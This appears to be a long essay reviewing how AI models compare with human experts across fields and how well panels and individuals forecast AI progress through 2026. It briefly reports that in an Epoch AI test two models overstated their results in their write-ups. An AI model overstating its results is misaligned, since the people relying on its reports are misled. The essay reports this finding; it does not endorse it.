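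Epoch AI reported a much less favourable result the same month in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* It asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. In July, Kirgis and colleagues had described a test of whole research projects in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* Agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had originally worked on them rejected both results.

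The studies used very different human baselines. Jaffe and Sherburn compared the model with people working on the same tasks. Epoch AI compared models with a method that had already succeeded, and researchers try many methods for each one that works well enough to publish. Given the same budget, most experts might also have achieved only a small part of that method's gain. So Opus 5.5 could be better than the best of 24 specialists while models remain well short of what the whole field produces.

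The tasks also required different skills. In TasteVal, the model had to choose good experiments and interpret them correctly. To invent a training method, a model has to come up with the idea itself. Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to produce work that would satisfy an expert on every point. Overstated results do more damage in that kind of work, because a reader relies on the write-up.

Differences between the models also explain some of the gap. With efficiency doubling every three months, a July result could be well out of date by October. Epoch AI tested two newer models, which did better but didn't fully solve the task. Their training data already included the human method, so the improvement could come from better research or from recalling that method.

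### Biology and the prediction of science

In biology, the most informative comparison with specialists is BioMysteryBench, a set of 99 questions about real, noisy data that Anthropic published in the first half of 2026. A typical task is to identify which gene scientists disabled in a set of samples. The question writers took the answers from known facts about the data, so a model could in principle be right where every expert was wrong. Up to five experts tried each question, and 76 questions had at least one correct expert answer. No expert solved the other 23.

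According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new benchmark claims Claude can match human experts in bioinformatics*, Claude Mythos Preview answered 82.6% of the first group correctly and 29.6% of the second. That is about 70% of all the questions. A panel of specialists would have scored 77% if it got credit whenever any member was right. The model thus scored slightly below the panel, which fits Anthropic's judgement that it matches expert performance. Anthropic's smaller Haiku 4.5 scored 36.8% on the first group and 5.2% on the second.

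Mythos Preview was much less reliable on the questions that experts could not solve. Anthropic ran every question five times. On questions that experts could solve, the model usually got all five attempts right or all five wrong, but when it solved a harder one, it typically succeeded in only one or two of the five attempts. A biologist with a problem that hard would get several different answers and need another way to tell which was correct.

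Knowing how science works also doesn't make a model good at predicting what scientists will find. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, built questions from 4,760 scientific advances in eight disciplines and tested six models on events after their training data ended. GPT-5.4 correctly chose which of four approaches would produce an advance 79% of the time, against 25% for guessing. On whether an advance would happen by a certain date, it was right 49% of the time, about the same as a coin toss. None of the six models scored above 53% on these date questions, while always answering "no" would have scored 57%.

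GPT-5.4's predicted dates for advances were also 9.5 months too late on average. One question concerned a new type of opioid that would strengthen pain relief in mice without further slowing their breathing. GPT-5.4 predicted this finding for November 2029, but it appeared in December 2025. Letting models search the earlier literature reduced this error but did not eliminate it.

These results are weaker evidence against cross-domain ability than they look. They compare the models only with chance, so they don't show that scientists would predict better, and few people could say which narrow finding will appear by which month. The models are also older than the ones that produced the autumn's mathematics results. Still, choosing among research projects requires some sense of which will succeed, and a model that predicts this no better than chance would be a poor judge of which projects a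 laboratory should fund.

### Everyday and physical work

The evidence on office work is less clear. Saha spent a day using GPT-5.5 Pro on routine research work that would previously have taken him weeks, but that is one specialist's experience in the field where models are strongest. Naam, however, found that models at OpenAI complete much shorter tasks in real research than METR's trend implies. Understanding AI suggests that a model might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding or produce a podcast. This is conjecture, but both jobs involve other people's wishes and many small judgements that no program can score.

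Robots have the lowest human standard to meet, since any healthy adult can walk through an unfamiliar house and pick things up. Yet Newman saw almost no progress in robotics in 2026. This fits Steinhardt's argument from evolution, though a shortage of training data would have the same effect.

The table sets out which standard models had met in each field by the end of 2026.

| Task | Human reference group | Have models passed it? |
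|---|---|---|
| Settling famous open problems in mathematics | The whole profession, by problems resolved per year | Yes, sometimes with expert guidance |
| Building new mathematical theory | Leading mathematicians | Unknown |
| Translating a known proof into Lean | A community of specialists | Yes in speed, no in clarity |
| Choosing AI experiments | The best of 24 recruited experts | Yes, on eight tasks |
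| Inventing an AI training method | The researchers behind a successful method | No |
| Solving puzzles in biological data | A single specialist | About level |
| Solving puzzles in biological data | The best answer from up to five specialists | Not quite, as of early 2026 |
| Predicting scientific advances | None; the comparison was with chance | No better than chance on whether they happen |
| General physical work | An ordinary adult | No |

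"Better than people in many fields" can mean that a model matches competent specialists or that it beats the best ones. For desk work with clear answers, the evidence is consistent with the first meaning. The second holds so far only for certain tasks in mathematics, programming and AI research.

### What lets progress spread

Models do best in fields where checking an answer is easy and reliable. Suppose a model solves a problem on one attempt in twenty. If attempts are independent and a program can recognise a correct answer, a hundred attempts will produce at least one correct answer 99% of the time, and the program will find it. Without the program, the user has a hundred answers, about five of them right, and no way to tell which. Mythos Preview's results on the hardest biology questions look much like the case without a checker. Developers can also use the checker in reinforcement learning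 to improve the next model.

Even with automatic checking, someone must state the question correctly. Left to Solve, a website where volunteers point their AI agents at open problems, reported 2,616 solutions within days of its launch in late November. But *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* (Tom's Guide) notes that some agents produced valid proofs for wrongly formulated questions, and that many of the problems were minor. In fields such as law or management, people often disagree about what counts as a correct answer, and there may be nothing to formalise.

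Even where an answer is clear, feedback can be slow. Defector's article places the sciences on a scale from deductive to inductive. Theoretical computer science comes just after mathematics and has also had a run of major results, while physics and biology eventually depend on experiments. If a laboratory test takes three months, a model can learn from four rounds in a year, however fast it runs. Better simulations could shorten the wait, but only once enough experiments have shown that they are accurate.

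Plentiful data can partly make up for slow feedback. Anthropic credits Claude's results on BioMysteryBench partly to its broad knowledge and partly to its habit of trying several methods and choosing the answer they agree on. That habit is a rough substitute for a way to verify answers, but it fails when all the methods share a mistake. Robots have less of both advantages, because no one has a record of human movement comparable to the written record of human thought.

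Progress could also spread because a skill learned in one field helps in another. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime advocate of AI safety, argues that the methods behind the Riemann proof should work for anything that can definitely be tested, including improvements to AI itself. If he is right, progress would reach most of engineering quickly, and better models from AI research would later bring it to other fields. Understanding AI takes the opposite possibility just as seriously, that this kind of intelligence doesn't generalise far beyond mathematics and programming.

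Tests of AI research are the best available evidence on transfer, because the field is testable and close to mathematics. They support some transfer. Opus 5.5 was excellent at choosing experiments, but strong mathematical ability did not let GPT-5.6 Sol invent a first-rate training method. Rerunning the Epoch AI test on a method newer than the models' training data would show whether the November models have closed that gap.

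### Whether one scale of ability is justified

The ECI depends on different abilities rising together. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) tested this by comparing the scores of 34 models from 10 developers on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, and GPQA, a set of science questions. The correlation was 0.72, where 1 means the two scores rise in perfect step. Squaring it gives 0.52, so a model's programming score accounts for about half of the variation in science scores.

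Amin's fitted line is:

GPQA score = 46.4 + 0.513 × SWE-bench score

Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.8% on SWE-bench, which gives a predicted GPQA score of 87.9%. Its actual score was 91.3%. The prediction was close, but any single prediction has a margin of error of 16 points either way, which is often larger than the gap between a mediocre and an excellent model. A score of 72% would also have been within the expected range.

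The pattern also differs between developers. Across Google's models, each extra point in programming was associated with 1.15 extra points in science, compared with only 0.23 across DeepSeek's. Each slope is based on four to ten models and could easily change. Developers can also shift the balance between the two domains from one release to the next. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 13 points lower in science than its programming score predicted, while Opus 4.6 scored higher than predicted. Giving GPT-5.4 more computation for reasoning shifted its balance almost 8 points towards science without any retraining.

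A correlation of 0.72 may also overstate how closely the skills are linked. Amin's models date from June 2024 to March 2026, and newer models are better at almost everything. Two unrelated skills would still be correlated if developers improved both over that period, just as height and vocabulary rise together in growing children. A better test would be to compare models of the same age, or to train a model on one skill alone and see whether the other improves.

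In Wu and colleagues' results, Llama 3.3, an older open model, was the worst of six models at identifying how an advance would come about but the best at predicting when. A forecaster who ranked the six models by their multiple-choice scores alone would have gotten their order on timing almost entirely wrong.

A single scale therefore summarizes models' average performance on tests like these reasonably well, but it is a poor guide to their performance in any particular field. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were roughly tied on the ECI, but a laboratory or law firm choosing between them would still have to test both on its own work. Extending the index to 2030 likewise forecasts average performance rather than performance in a particular field. Programs can grade both of Amin's tests, so even a perfect correlation between them would not show that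 models improve equally fast at work that only people can judge.

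## How expert and superforecaster panels have fared

Panel forecasts rely on people's judgment rather than a fitted line. Panelists may extend trends, but they can also account for a new training method, a flawed test or a rule that delays a result. Since 2021, researchers have put questions about AI to panels of specialists and to superforecasters, who have a proven record in scored forecasting tournaments. Enough of those questions have now been resolved to compare the forecasts with the outcomes.

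### Scoring a panel

For a yes-or-no question, each panelist gives a probability. For a quantity such as a test score, panelists usually give a median, which they think the result is equally likely to be above or below, and a 25th and a 75th percentile, between which the result should fall half the time. Organisers often use the median of the panelists' answers as the panel's forecast.

The usual penalty for a yes-or-no forecast is the Brier score:

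(p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. If the event really has probability q, the expected penalty is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². This is smallest when p = q, so forecasters do best by reporting what they believe. Scoring rules for percentiles also reward forecasters for reporting what they believe, but they use lopsided penalties. In a common rule for the 75th percentile, the penalty per point is three times as large when the result lands above the forecast as when it lands below.

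Most superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2% in one year of a geopolitical forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, a 2015 study found that superforecasters judged events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days away. Their skill at geopolitical questions doesn't guarantee the same skill at forecasting AI benchmarks several years ahead.

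If a panel gives an event a probability of 2.3% and the event happens, the panel may still have been right, because about one in 43 such events should happen. But the result favours a rival who said 40% by about 17 to one. Several independent misses in the same direction are harder to explain as bad luck. Scores on different AI tests are not independent, though, since one new model can raise them all in the same week.

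### The 2021 forecasts of MATH and MMLU

In August 2021 Steinhardt's research group commissioned forecasts through Hypermind, a site where forecasters compete for prize money. Between 60 and 70 people predicted the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
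| MMLU (school and professional exams) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in video) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, with images altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the forecasters' 90% prediction intervals. The forecasters had expected a MATH score of about 52% in 2025, and even that forecast had surprised Steinhardt.

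However, the MATH forecast was too low only because Google published Minerva's score on the day the question closed. A day earlier, the record was still about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. The forecasters' main mistake was giving almost no probability to a jump of that size on a test that few people had yet seriously tried to solve.

Low pay might explain some of the error, since the prizes averaged only about $20 per person per question. But Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group with a good track record, around $2,500 to forecast the 2026 MATH score. The group gave only about a 25% chance of a score above 50.3%, which Minerva reached four years early.

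The second year went better for some forecasters. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) scored predictions for June 2023, including his own, published a year earlier. The MATH record had reached 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the MMLU result was at his 66th. The crowd on Metaculus did slightly better. The MMLU result again fell far outside the range Hypermind's forecasters gave. Their median was 72.5% when Steinhardt made his forecast, and he pointed out then that combining two existing models would give 74.2%.

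His reasoning held up fairly well too. He had listed specific ways MATH scores might improve and thought some of them would together add about 14 points. Most of these improvements happened, and the gain was about 18 points. He had forgotten that developers would also train larger models on more text. Extrapolating from past scores might have made up for that kind of omission.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

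The Forecasting Research Institute ran a much larger test, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, between June and October 2022. In it, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts forecast AI progress, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. The organisers paid participants for accuracy and for arguments that persuaded others, but the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few participants changed their minds.

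By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had an answer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the AI results that occurred. QuALITY is a test of reading comprehension on long passages.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
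| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Individually, most of these misses are unremarkable. If the four results were independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a probability of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' figures about 1 in 500. If a single advance in language models decided all four, the table would be no stronger as evidence than its least likely result, to which the superforecasters gave 2.3% and the experts 8.6%. The truth is somewhere between these extremes, and the experts did better in either case.

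The experts may have done better partly because they kept up with the news. In the first stage of the tournament, superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the 2024 MATH score would exceed 55%. Steinhardt attributes this to their missing Minerva, which had come out around the time those forecasts were due. Experts were more likely to know about it. One reader of the tournament report noted that 51% of experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters, so the experts who finished may also have been more interested in fast AI progress than their colleagues were.

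Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat simple algorithms that predicted no change or extended the current trend. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not clearly outperform trend extrapolation.

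This is evidence that a forecaster should start from the trend, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. Many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and simple rules predict those well. The algorithms' overall score therefore doesn't show that a trend line would have predicted the Olympiad gold.

Participants were too pessimistic about scores on AI tests but too optimistic about climate technology, which companies had to build and pay for. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year. Superforecasters had predicted 32 times as much and experts 60 times as much.

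### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In June 2025 the institute launched a panel that answers new questions about AI roughly every month. Its 339 experts include highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy researchers (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). About 60 superforecasters and a sample of the public also answer the questions. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first surveys and explained their forecasts in writing.

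In Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), experts estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of these seven mathematical problems, only one of which had been solved when the experts responded in August and September 2025. The median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. For 2040, a quarter of the experts gave less than 30% and another quarter gave more than 81%.

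An internal OpenAI model settled the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, as Scientific American reported, and the Riemann proof followed in November. The 60% forecast was therefore correct in putting the odds above even, and the panel's error was about timing. That error was partly due to the prize rules. The Clay institute waits at least two years after a solution is published before it awards a prize. Many of the panelists with low forecasts, who were predicting an award as much as a proof, argued that this wait almost ruled out 2027 and 2030 whatever happened in mathematics.

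Other reasons for low forecasts look weaker now. Some panelists noted that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years, which is a zeroth-order argument. Others thought that current kinds of model could not produce the new concepts a solution would need. Panelists with high forecasts often cited a remark by the head of Google DeepMind in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians were within a year or a year and a half of solving one of the problems. His estimate was only slightly too early, though a different company succeeded first.

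Exact wording also matters when comparing panels. The Metaculus question *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. Its 17 forecasters gave a median of December 2035. A solution that a mathematician guided, like the Riemann proof, might count for the expert panel but not for Metaculus.

Most of the panel's questions ask about 2027, 2030 or 2040, so only a few results are available so far. In two of them, the experts again underestimated test scores. The median expert expected models to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, but models had nearly solved it by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a programming test, the experts predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future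 of AI Research and Development*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025.

A reader of the post pointed out that the programming score came from a set of 15 problems, so 33% means five correct answers and the experts' 14% corresponds to about two. Earlier models had already solved three of the problems between them. The experts still underestimated progress, but only by about three problems, so the result is less dramatic than it sounds.

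The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports that panelists raised their estimates of AI's likely impact by 2040. They rated that impact on a ten-level scale, where level 8 is comparable to electricity and level 9 to agriculture. Over nine months, the average rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts who answered both times, and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters.

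The same survey gave a median date of 2050 for AGI, assuming it arrives this century, which the median expert thought 80% likely. To count as AGI, a commercial system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Panelists also had to predict when most of the panel would agree that such a system exists, so the date includes however long they take to agree. Readers had objected to similar wording in a 2025 question about rapid progress because it asked for a prediction of the panel's later opinion. The institute revised its report after those objections, according to comments on Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

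The survey's most useful short-term test is its forecast of METR's time horizon. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the best model succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take people 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted that this would rise to 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster predicted 3.5. On 8 May METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. In September 80,000 Hours still put the figure at about three hours, so the forecast for December may turn out to be quite good, although it had looked certain to be too low after the May result.

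The longer forecast is harder to reconcile with the trend. Going from a horizon of 3.1 hours to eight hours takes less than one and a half doublings, or about six months at the recent pace and ten months at the older, slower one. The median expert gave an even chance of reaching eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. Both forecasts, which will be easy to score, implied a sharp slowdown.

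### Forecasts of a laboratory trial

Forecasters made the opposite error about a biology experiment. In mid-2025, Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran a randomised trial to test whether language models help novices with laboratory work. Before the results came in, 77 forecasters predicted what share of participants would complete all three core tasks, with and without models. Parry, Williams and colleagues compared these predictions with the outcome in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*

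| Group | Median forecast, internet only | Median forecast, internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 30 biosecurity experts | Between the other two groups | Between the other two groups |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecasters expected models to more than double the success rate, but the trial detected no significant difference. With 153 participants, the measured rates correspond to about five successes in the internet-only group and four in the group with models, so chance could account for some of the error. The forecast for the internet-only group was reasonable, since five or fewer successes would still occur about one time in eleven if the true rate were 12%. The forecast for the group with models was clearly too high, since four or fewer successes would occur less than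 once in 200 trials if the true rate were as low as the superforecasters' 16%.

The virologists and superforecasters erred for different reasons. The virologists' median for participants with models was about 35 points too high, and roughly two thirds of that came from overestimating how well novices would do without a model. Perhaps people who have done this work for years forget how hard it is for a beginner. The virologists expected models to add only ten points. The superforecasters judged the difficulty of the tasks almost exactly, and nearly all of their error came from misjudging how much the models would help.

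The ranking is uncertain because the groups are small and it comes from only one trial. None of the differences that Parry and colleagues tested was statistically significant, though superforecasters came first and virologists last in more than three quarters of their simulated resamples. The superforecasters' lead here is compatible with the experts' lead on AI benchmarks in the 2022 tournament, because following AI research helps predict a test score but may not help predict what a novice does at a laboratory bench.

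The forecasters who predicted the trial's results most accurately saw only slightly less danger than the group as a whole. Before seeing the results, the median forecaster gave a 0.3% chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. The median among the 15 most accurate was 0.18%. Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again after learning the results. Their median fell to 0.2%, and 30 of them did not change their estimate.

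### Whether the errors form a pattern

Together these cases suggest that panels underestimate how well models will do on tests and overestimate their practical effects. The closest comparison comes from biology, where experts made both errors. In a July 2025 study, the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) found that early that year models had passed a level on a virology test that most experts had not expected until 2030. In the Active Site trial, experts overestimated how much models would help. One explanation is that forecasters treat the rough link between test scores and usefulness as stronger than it is. People who know that a model scores well on questions about laboratory work may assume that a novice can turn its answers into working experiments.

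A survey of forecasts for 2025 fits the pattern much less well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored 421 people. Most were early in their AI careers, and half expected machines to outperform workers at every task by 2030. They predicted 40% on FrontierMath, and the result was 40.7%. They were also nearly exact on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. They underestimated scores on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, by 20 points and overestimated those on SWE-bench Verified by seven.

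Those forecasters mostly underestimated practical effects, whereas the pattern would predict overestimates. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but the figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting point of $4.7 billion. Even from the correct one, about $6.4 billion, threefold annual growth, the fastest that many of them assumed, would have produced only $19.2 billion. They also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk to "high", which it did. However, they overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

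Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, had found no clear pattern among the biggest errors in an earlier Metaculus tournament on AI progress, in which the crowd only narrowly beat chance. Even in 2021, the Hypermind forecasters overestimated progress on one of their four tests, which measured resistance to altered images.

The evidence for the first half of the pattern is reasonably good. Between 2021 and 2025, panels of generalists and of mixed experts repeatedly underestimated models' scores in mathematics and on exams, while people who followed AI closely were often much closer. The second half rests mainly on one trial with nine successful participants. Revenue is evidence against it, as is the Navier–Stokes solution, which was a research result rather than a test score. A company's sales, a novice's laboratory skills and a mathematical proof have too little in common for forecasters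 to make the same mistake about all of them.

After seeing the trial's results, most forecasters lowered their expectations for future versions. The median forecaster now expects a repeat of the trial with newer models to have a success rate of 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Those figures are close to the last result, much as the Hypermind forecasters stayed close to a MATH score of 7% in 2021.

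## How trend-based forecasts by individuals have fared

Individual forecasters usually publish their reasoning, so a reader can see which assumption failed as well as whether the final number was right. A panel's median does not show the reasoning behind each answer.

Steinhardt based his forecasts on trends. So did Ajeya Cotra, who wrote an influential 2020 report on AI timelines and now works at METR; Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher; and Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic. *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, combined trend models with a story. The heads of AI companies seldom show a calculation, but their predictions with dates reach far more people. The best known come from Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI.

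The first table lists forecasts whose date has passed or whose result arrived early.

| Forecast | Made | Due | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus: 92% on MATH | 2023 | 2025 | Passed in September 2024 |
| Metaculus: gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2023 | 2028 | Reached in July 2025 |
| Musk: AI smarter than any single human | 2024 | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Altman: AI agents join the workforce | January 2025 | End of 2025 | Missed, though graders differ on similar claims |
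| Amodei: AI writes 90% of code | March 2025 | September 2025 | Missed |
| *AI 2027*: 85% on SWE-bench Verified | April 2025 | Mid-2025 | Missed, at 74.5% |
| *AI 2027*: $18 billion in annualised revenue for the leading company | April 2025 | End of 2025 | Slightly low, at about $20 billion |
| Schrittwieser: models work autonomously for a full day | September 2025 | Mid-2026 | Met at 50% success, not at 80% |
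| OpenAI: AI makes very small discoveries | 2025 | 2026 | Far exceeded in mathematics |
| Cotra: top ECI score of 169 | January 2026 | End of 2026 | Too low, at 174 in November |

The second lists forecasts that are still open.

| Forecast | Made | Due | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra: transformative AI, median around 2050 | 2020 | 2050s | One key input was far too slow |
| Steinhardt: better than most professional mathematicians at proving theorems | 2023 | 2030 | Met in substance; no one has run his test |
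| Steinhardt: several days of autonomous work | 2023 | 2030 | Roughly met on well-specified software tasks |
| Aschenbrenner: AGI | 2024 | 2027 | Undecided |
| Anthropic: AI at the level of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines | March 2025 | Early 2027 | Shown only in mathematics |
| *AI 2027*: coding automation, then superintelligence | April 2025 | 2027 | Running late, by its authors' reckoning |
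| Schrittwieser: parity with experts in many industries | September 2025 | End of 2026 | Met on one test, not shown in real jobs |
| Cotra: 24-hour time horizon | January 2026 | End of 2026 | Probably too low |
| Amodei: AI does most software engineering from start to finish | January 2026 | January 2027 | Undecided |
| Musk: AI surpasses human intelligence | January 2026 | End of 2026 | No sign of it on any broad definition |

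So far, each of Steinhardt's forecasts for 2030 has either come true or remained open, partly because it is early to check them. A forecast can come true years before its due date, but it usually can't be proven wrong until then.

### Steinhardt's predictions

Both Metaculus medians that Steinhardt used for mathematics underestimated the pace of progress. In September 2024, OpenAI reported a MATH score of 94.8% for its o1 model, and the Olympiad gold came three years earlier than forecast. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think reached the gold standard in 2025 with 35 points out of 42, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a public record of predictions. A year later, several systems scored a perfect 42.

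Steinhardt's own forecast, that a 2030 model would prove well-posed theorems better than most professional mathematicians, has also largely come true early. Models that settle open research problems would very probably beat the median professor at proving five theorems from a combinatorics journal. But his test also required the model to be faster, and no one has run it.

His forecast of several days of autonomous work is harder to score, because he didn't give a success rate, a kind of task, or the length of a day. He wrote that a model running at five times human speed would need a check every several hours. That fits eight-hour days, since three of them would take such a model about five hours, while three 24-hour days would take more than 14. On that reading, the threshold is roughly 24 hours of human work. In July 2026, Wiblin (*What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, 2026)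 put the best models at 12 to 24 hours on cleanly specified programming tasks. They were close to the threshold four years early, but only on such tasks and at about 50% success.

His forecast of superhuman hacking can't be judged because he didn't specify which people the model had to outperform. The Metaculus median forecast for 2027, a score of 80% on the programming test APPS, may never get a clear answer either, since developers now mostly report scores on newer tests.

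His estimate of 1.8 million human-years of work, which assumed a training run of 10²⁸ FLOP, is still unresolved. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, but four more years of fourfold growth from there would still bring compute above 10²⁸. He gave a 40% chance that a model could assemble a scale-replica Ferrari, and slow progress in robotics has made that look less likely.

### Biological anchors

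In her 2020 report, Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative model and when developers would be able to afford it. Trends could not answer the first question, so she combined six hypotheses drawn from biology, weighted by plausibility. One based the estimate on the computation done by all animal brains over evolutionary history, about 10⁴⁵ FLOP. The ones she trusted most started from the computing power of a human brain and differed in the length of the tasks the model had to learn to plan for. To answer the second question, she projected three trends: spending on AI, the price of computation, and algorithmic efficiency.

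Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* revisits Cotra's model with five years of data. It draws on a 2025 report card by John Crox, who used Epoch AI's figures to check Tom Davidson's later version of the model. Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and chip prices. They failed to account for longer training runs, but their much larger error was on algorithmic progress. Cotra expected algorithmic efficiency to improve about 30% a year, and it improved about 200%.

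Effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, while the forecasters had expected 3.6-fold. In Davidson's model, it had to grow by about twelve orders of magnitude, which would take nearly 22 years at a constant 3.6-fold a year and under 12 years at 10.7-fold. When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into the model, it gave 2030 as the date for AGI.

Cotra's 30% came mainly from a single paper on how much less computation researchers needed, between 2012 and 2019, to match AlexNet, an early image-recognition model. The requirement had halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 68% a year. Cotra lowered this because she expected slower gains on a transformative task, which researchers could not optimise directly. Her adjustment accounts for about a third of the error, measured on a logarithmic scale. The rest came from using an old task as the measure. Later research found that algorithms improve much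 faster on hard tasks at the frontier than on old ones where people have already found the easy gains.

She had warned readers that she had spent the least time on this input. A critic who writes as Nostalgebraist noticed the weakness early, but mentioned it almost in passing while arguing about the price of chips. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research objected that the model used single values for its growth rates instead of ranges. Ranges might have made an early date seem less unlikely. The published version gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now expect.

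Astral Codex Ten calls the headline date about twenty years too late. That judgment rests on newer forecasts, because no one has yet built the system in question. Events so far have tested the model's inputs. They have also provided evidence against the view of one of the model's critics, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expected AI methods to change too much for a measure like effective compute to capture.

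### AI 2027 and its grades

*AI 2027* made numerical predictions for specific dates, which makes it easier to grade than most scenarios. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) divides the actual pace of progress on each measure by the predicted pace, so 1 means progress was on schedule and 0.5 means it was half as fast as predicted. Averaging by category gave about 0.65.

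The predictions in *AI 2027* varied widely in accuracy. *AI 2027* expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual gain was about a fifth as large. Revenue was slightly ahead of the forecast. The estimated boost from AI to software research was behind the forecast, mainly because the authors had since lowered their estimate of the initial boost.

The grade for METR's 80% time horizon depends on which line counts as the forecast. The horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the forecasters' model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had graphed, which contained an error. The overall grade also depends on the method of averaging. A simple mean of all 15 predictions gives 0.75 and the median gives 0.84. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, which the forecasters thought deserved less weight, so they chose the method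 that gave them the lower grade.

They judged most of their descriptive predictions to be on schedule, including one that AI agents would impress in demonstrations but often fail in practice. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) broadly agrees, noting that shopping and browsing agents struggled to win users while coding agents improved enormously. The authors admit that some of their predictions were easy because they were already true in April 2025. They had expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but put the actual lead at two months at most.

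By August 2026 the grade had risen to between 70% and 90% of the scenario's pace, according to the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), also from the AI Futures Project. Some of the rise came from dropping the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the missed one on SWE-bench. The project marked two predictions as clear failures. China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort, and a poll of what Americans consider the country's main problem showed no rise in concern about AI. The project calculated that at 75% of the scenario's pace, an "automated coder" would arrive in mid-2027. It defines this as an AI that the leading company would rather keep than all its human programmers.

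Evidence from November is mixed. METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. thezvi reads this as several months ahead of the scenario, in which AI speeds up software research 1.9-fold by the end of 2026. METR did not attribute all of the acceleration to AI, so the comparison somewhat favors the scenario. But the task lengths inside OpenAI that Naam compared with METR's trend have grown far more slowly than the scenario implies. Both findings can be true if models speed up research by doing very many short tasks.

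### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

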